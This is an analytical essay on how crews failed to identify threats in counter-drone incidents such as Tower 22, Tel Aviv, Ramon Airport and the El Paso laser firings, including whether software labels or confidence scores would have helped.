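Investigators know which aircraft was friendly or civilian, so the clues that pointed to the right answer stand out. The crews saw those clues along with much else, which on Vincennes included gunfire, intelligence warnings and a reading that seemed to come from an F-14. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials have repeatedly stressed that the Gettysburg shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of combat. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how likely another crew would have been to prevent it. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how often crews with similar information correctly held fire.

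The Vincennes tapes have gaps. Investigators could recover the button presses of many operators but not those of Rogers and his two main advisers, so nobody can check what those three called up on their consoles. The report's list of recorded voice circuits doesn't include the internal one that carried the altitude reports, so the exact words are missing and can't be used to test the range-for-altitude explanation. Fogarty also lacked the airliner's flight recorders.

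Even so, the tapes corrected a seriously wrong account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving, exceeding 500 mph and flying outside its normal corridor. Without the recordings, the crew's sincere but mistaken memories might have become the official account.

The Navy holds the information missing from public accounts of the Gettysburg case. It redacted many of the report's conclusions, the names of those involved and any punishments. The public accounts also omit how often the crew queried the two jets, what the display showed when no reply came, and who changed "unknown" to "missile". Those details would show how much of the error came from a wrong label and how much from a missing label.

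## Investigations of counter-drone incidents

The public knows less about counter-drone failures than about the two warship shootdowns. For most incidents, the only official findings are a few sentences that reporters got from a military briefing. The fullest account is about Tower 22, an American base in Jordan.

When a drone gets through or a weapon hits the wrong object, the sensors may have missed or lost the object, or a person or program may have mislabeled it. Someone may also have overlooked or dismissed a correct warning, or failed to act despite good reason to. A better classifier would help mainly with wrong labels.

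### The attack on Tower 22

Tower 22 housed about 350 troops near Jordan's borders with Syria and Iraq. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Washington Post obtained the Army's investigation report, and Stars and Stripes (2025) republished the Post's account. The report has more than 4,500 pages, but the Army withheld over half of them and redacted much of the rest.

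| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 4 a.m. | The base receives an intelligence report that militias have discussed a drone attack on social media. The second-in-command tells the watch crew to "stay vigilant" |
| 5:30 a.m. | The crew watches a US drone finish a surveillance flight |
| 5:31 a.m. | The screen pings and shows an unknown object approaching from the south, while the crew and its surveillance camera follow the friendly drone |
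| 5:35 a.m. | The attack drone hits |

Nobody ordered the troops to take cover until after the explosion. Crew members told investigators they had not seen the attack drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter.

The published account doesn't make clear whether one of those objects was the attack drone, so the crew may have seen the attacker and misjudged it, or overlooked it while watching something else. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", which could describe either error.

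### How the explanation changed

Officials and investigators gave three different explanations over about 15 months.

| Date of report | Explanation | Type of failure | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2024 | The crew mistook the attacker for the returning US drone | Wrong identity | Better identification of friendly drones |
| February 6, 2024 | The drone probably flew too low for anyone to detect it | Sensor failure | Better radar |
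| April 2025 | The screen showed an unknown object, and nobody assessed it | Overlooked or dismissed cue, then failure to act | Better training, staffing and procedures |

Two unnamed officials said the drone that killed US troops in Jordan may have been mistaken for a friendly one (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). The military's initial assessment was that it probably went undetected (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*). The second explanation seemed plausible because an airman who had served at the base told The Intercept that one of its radars was broken 80% of the time (*American Base in Jordan Where Drone Killed 3 U.S. Troops*, 2024).

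Both early explanations were partly right. The friendly drone did contribute, but apparently by distracting the crew rather than by being confused with the attacker. Detection was also a weakness, since the Army had turned down a request for a radar better suited to drones. But a designer who relied on either explanation in February 2024 would have worked on the wrong problem. The same caution applies to incidents for which the military has published only initial findings.

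### What a label or score might have changed

Tower 22's radars did not classify objects as drones, which the investigators considered a contributing factor. A label such as "drone, 70%" would have given the crew reason to doubt that the object was a bird. An alarm linked to the label might also have drawn their attention away from the landing. Four minutes is far longer than the decision times in the earlier time budget.

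A label could also have failed. A console that keeps low-confidence alerts quiet might only have pinged, and the crew could have mistaken a correctly labelled drone for the friendly one. A wrong "bird" label would have supported what crew members already thought about the objects they remembered.

The base had jammers but no weapon that could shoot a drone down. Max Ferguson and Russell Lemler, two officers who commanded bases in Iraq at the time, write for West Point's Modern War Institute that jamming drones on a preprogrammed route was less effective than shooting at them. But they report that bunkers protected everyone inside, even from direct hits. Sounding the alarm was therefore probably the most useful thing the crew could do, and it requires much less certainty than firing a weapon.

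Suppose a missed attack is 100 times as harmful as a needless trip to the bunkers. By the same formula as for engagements, the crew should sound the alarm when the chance of an attack is above about 1%. If one unknown track in 1,000 is an attack drone, the chance is only 0.1%, too low to justify the alarm. A classifier score that is 19 times as likely for an attack drone as for anything else raises the chance to 1.9%, which justifies the alarm, although there would be about 53 false alarms for every real one. An intelligence report that made an attack 20 times as likely would raise the chance to 2%, enough to justify the alarm without a classifier.

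Whether troops would put up with so many false alarms probably depends on how often real attacks come. Ferguson and Lemler's brigade faced more than 170 attacks, and its troops accepted going to the bunkers several times a day. Tower 22 had largely escaped attack, so its troops might have been less patient.

A confidence score would have done little about the crew's other problems. Investigators cited "cumulative exhaustion" and inadequate drills. An enlisted leader, not an officer, was in charge of the night shift, and the crew did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. Even if the system had labeled the object a drone with certainty, the crew could not have learned from that who could order people to take cover. In response, the Army cut night shifts from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and added training, but none of these reported changes involved the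 display.

The investigators also faulted the base's leaders for not appreciating the risk of an attack, but commanders above them had misjudged it too. Four months earlier, those commanders had refused the base a system that could shoot down drones, because the only one available was needed for training in the United States.

If a console does show a label, the crew needs a quick way to check it. Ferguson and Lemler report that early radar software in Iraq and Syria took up to 14 mouse clicks to examine a track and launch a response. Assuming two seconds a click for illustration, 14 clicks would take 28 seconds, longer than the 19 seconds left for a Shahed-136 in the earlier time budget. Ferguson and Lemler's crews used bearing, altitude, range and speed to tell birds, balloons, attack drones and friendly aircraft apart, often well before a camera could see the object.

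### Drones that Israel detected but did not treat as hostile

On July 19, 2024, a long-range drone launched by the Houthis in Yemen hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv, killing one man. The Israeli Air Force had tracked it for about six minutes without classifying it as a threat, according to the initial inquiry (Fabian, 2024, *IAF tracked drone that hit Tel Aviv for 6 minutes*). Air defenses did not engage the drone, and no sirens sounded.

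Three days later, an air force official told reporters that the drone had been classified as a non-threat because of human error, and that the air force does not rely on automatic target classification. Its operators interpret the radar data themselves and rule out birds, clouds and harmless aircraft, as Lappin and Binnie report in *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*. It therefore seems that a person misclassified the drone, rather than accepting a wrong label from software.

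The defenders had mixed evidence about whether the Houthi drone was hostile. It came from the west, as most civilian aircraft do, but it flew much lower than an airliner, and the air force had expected that attacks might come from that direction. At about the same time, the defenders shot down another drone approaching from the east. A military spokesman denied that anyone had mistaken the Houthi drone for a friendly one.

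Gaps in tracking may have contributed. The Jerusalem Post reported that different radars covered different sectors and did not follow the drone continuously. *Iran Update, July 22, 2024* (Campa, Braverman and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to the drone's use of civilian flight corridors and its disappearance from Israeli radar. These accounts are compatible with six minutes of tracking if the gaps came before or during that time. An operator who picked up a new track might not have known the object's earlier path. The public accounts don't show whether this happened.

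A classifier might have caught the mistake by comparing the drone's speed and altitude with those of airliners. But software trained on years of harmless traffic from the west could also have learned to treat an approach from that direction as a sign that an aircraft was harmless.

According to i24NEWS, the military's inquiry into a Houthi drone strike on a residential building in Yavne, in central Israel, found that operators considered the drone suspicious but thought it might be civilian, and that they did not track it continuously. The drone was never labeled "hostile".

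In September 2025 a Houthi drone hit the passenger terminal at Ramon Airport in southern Israel, lightly injuring eight people. Ynet reported the air force's initial findings in *IDF: Houthi drone that hit Ramon Airport was not identified as 'hostile'*. The military's systems had detected the drone, which resembled earlier ones, and the military saw no sign that the systems had malfunctioned. But the drone had not been classified as hostile, so neither the interception system nor the alert system responded. The findings don't show whether an operator judged the drone harmless, software labelled it wrongly, or nobody assessed it.

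In both Yavne and Ramon, the lack of one label prevented both a warning and an interception. The military called the failure to sound sirens in Yavne an error. A console could let a "suspect" track set off a local siren while still requiring stronger evidence for an interception. This would be easier to justify on a small base than in a large city such as Tel Aviv, where a needless siren would disturb many people.

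According to Ynet, Israel has intercepted more than 98% of roughly 150 Houthi drones since the war began. This suggests that fatal misjudgments are rare, but the rate does not cover how operators treated civilian aircraft.

Before a drone struck near Binyamina in October 2024, Israeli forces detected two drones arriving from Lebanon, shot one down and lost contact with the other, according to preliminary findings reported by Shoval (2024). Residents reported a drone in time, but the military dismissed their warning. One possible reason is that operators trusted a screen that showed nothing, which would be an error of omission. The warning may instead have reached the wrong office or been too vague.

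### A balloon and a friendly drone in Texas

Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 show the opposite error. Near El Paso, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) personnel used a laser borrowed from the military against an object they believed to be a Mexican cartel's drone. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a military task force had trained them to use it. A US official told NPR that the object appeared to have been a mylar party balloon (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

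The evidence that the object was a balloon is fairly strong but comes mainly from unnamed officials. The Trump administration publicly blamed cartel drones for the subsequent closure of El Paso's airspace, and according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), the laser hit nothing. DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year, border task force shoots down* (2026), published in August, reports that the object was later identified as mylar balloons.

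If the object was a balloon, a person or software misclassified it as a drone. It isn't public whether software suggested the label, what confidence score the label had, or whether anyone looked at the object through a camera. Comparing the object's movement with the wind might have exposed the mistake, since a balloon can only drift.

About two weeks later, troops near Fort Hancock, 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone. US officials confirmed this to Altman and Newdick (2026) in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*. In a joint statement printed in CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. A Pentagon official said CBP had not told the military it was flying there, according to the Daily Herald's *US military used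 a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*.

The object was a drone, and the troops were wrong only about whose it was, so even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this. Like a missing IFF reply on Gettysburg, a drone's absence from the list of authorized flights is weak evidence that it is hostile unless friendly agencies report nearly all their flights. Telling operators how complete the list is would probably help more than improving the "drone" score.

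The military now uses the laser regularly. In September, officials told CBS News that it had downed 11 drones in less than two weeks and that they now coordinated regularly with the Federal Aviation Administration (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026). Neither that article nor DefenseScoop's August report gives a count of mistaken engagements.

### Sorting the incidents by type of failure

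| Incident | Detection | Label | Cue overlooked or dismissed | Action | Public evidence about the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 22 | Radar detected an object | None from the radar; possibly "bird" from the crew | The unknown object | No order to take cover | A ping and an unknown object |
| Tel Aviv | Detected, possibly with gaps | "Non-threat", from a person | Possibly the low altitude | No siren or interception | Only that the air force did not rely on automatic classification |
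| Yavne | Detected, with gaps | Suspicious but not hostile | Unclear | No siren or interception | None |
| Ramon Airport | Detected | Not hostile; source unknown | Unclear | No siren or interception | None |
| Binyamina | Detected, then lost | Unclear | The residents' warning | No timely response to the warning | None |
| El Paso | Detected | Balloon apparently taken for a drone | Unclear | Laser fired at a harmless object | None |
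| Fort Hancock | Detected | Right class, wrong identity | Unclear | Laser fired at a friendly drone | None |

No public evidence shows that an operator in these cases accepted a wrong label from software. Tower 22's radars supplied no class label, and people classified the Tel Aviv drone. Software may have supplied a wrong label in some of the other incidents, but none appears in the public accounts. These incidents therefore can't show whether automation bias is common among counter-drone operators.

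Divided attention is a better-supported explanation. At Tower 22 the crew was watching another aircraft, and in Tel Aviv and at Ramon the defenders were dealing with other drones at about the same time. But attackers often send several drones together, so some failures would coincide with other engagements even if divided attention played no part.

A technical problem can also cause a failure to act that outsiders would mistake for hesitation. Ferguson and Lemler describe several months in which a default safety setting, unknown to commanders, made interceptor missiles destroy themselves or fail to launch because the drones were too close to the base. Once commanders understood the setting, they adjusted it case by case, and the missiles hit far more of their targets.

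### Incidents that stay out of public view

A missed attack drone usually causes damage that the authorities have to explain, but a laser can burst a balloon over empty desert without anyone outside the unit noticing. The El Paso firing became widely known because the FAA closed the airspace several days later, according to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026). When an operator correctly rejects a wrong label, there is no incident to investigate.

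Uneven press coverage can badly distort comparisons between missed attackers and mistaken engagements. Suppose operators miss five attackers in a year and fire at 500 birds and balloons. If the press reports every missed attacker but only 1% of the mistaken engagements, the public hears of five of each, and the two errors look equally common.

Official secrecy further limits the evidence. In March 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate the Texas incidents, noting that the administration had called the incidents classified (Duckworth, 2026). In June the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of how well counter-drone systems work together, but the announcement, *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), contains no findings and does not mention operators' decisions. In August Senator Tammy Baldwin pressed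 for the release of an investigation into an Iranian drone strike that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. The Army had reportedly shared its initial findings with the families but not with the public (Baldwin, 2026).

Ferguson and Lemler's brigade put missile and radar data from all its engagements with attack drones on a classified Army network. Researchers with access could study how crews handled real attacks. Measuring how often crews recognized harmless tracks would also require records of the birds, balloons and friendly aircraft that nobody engaged.
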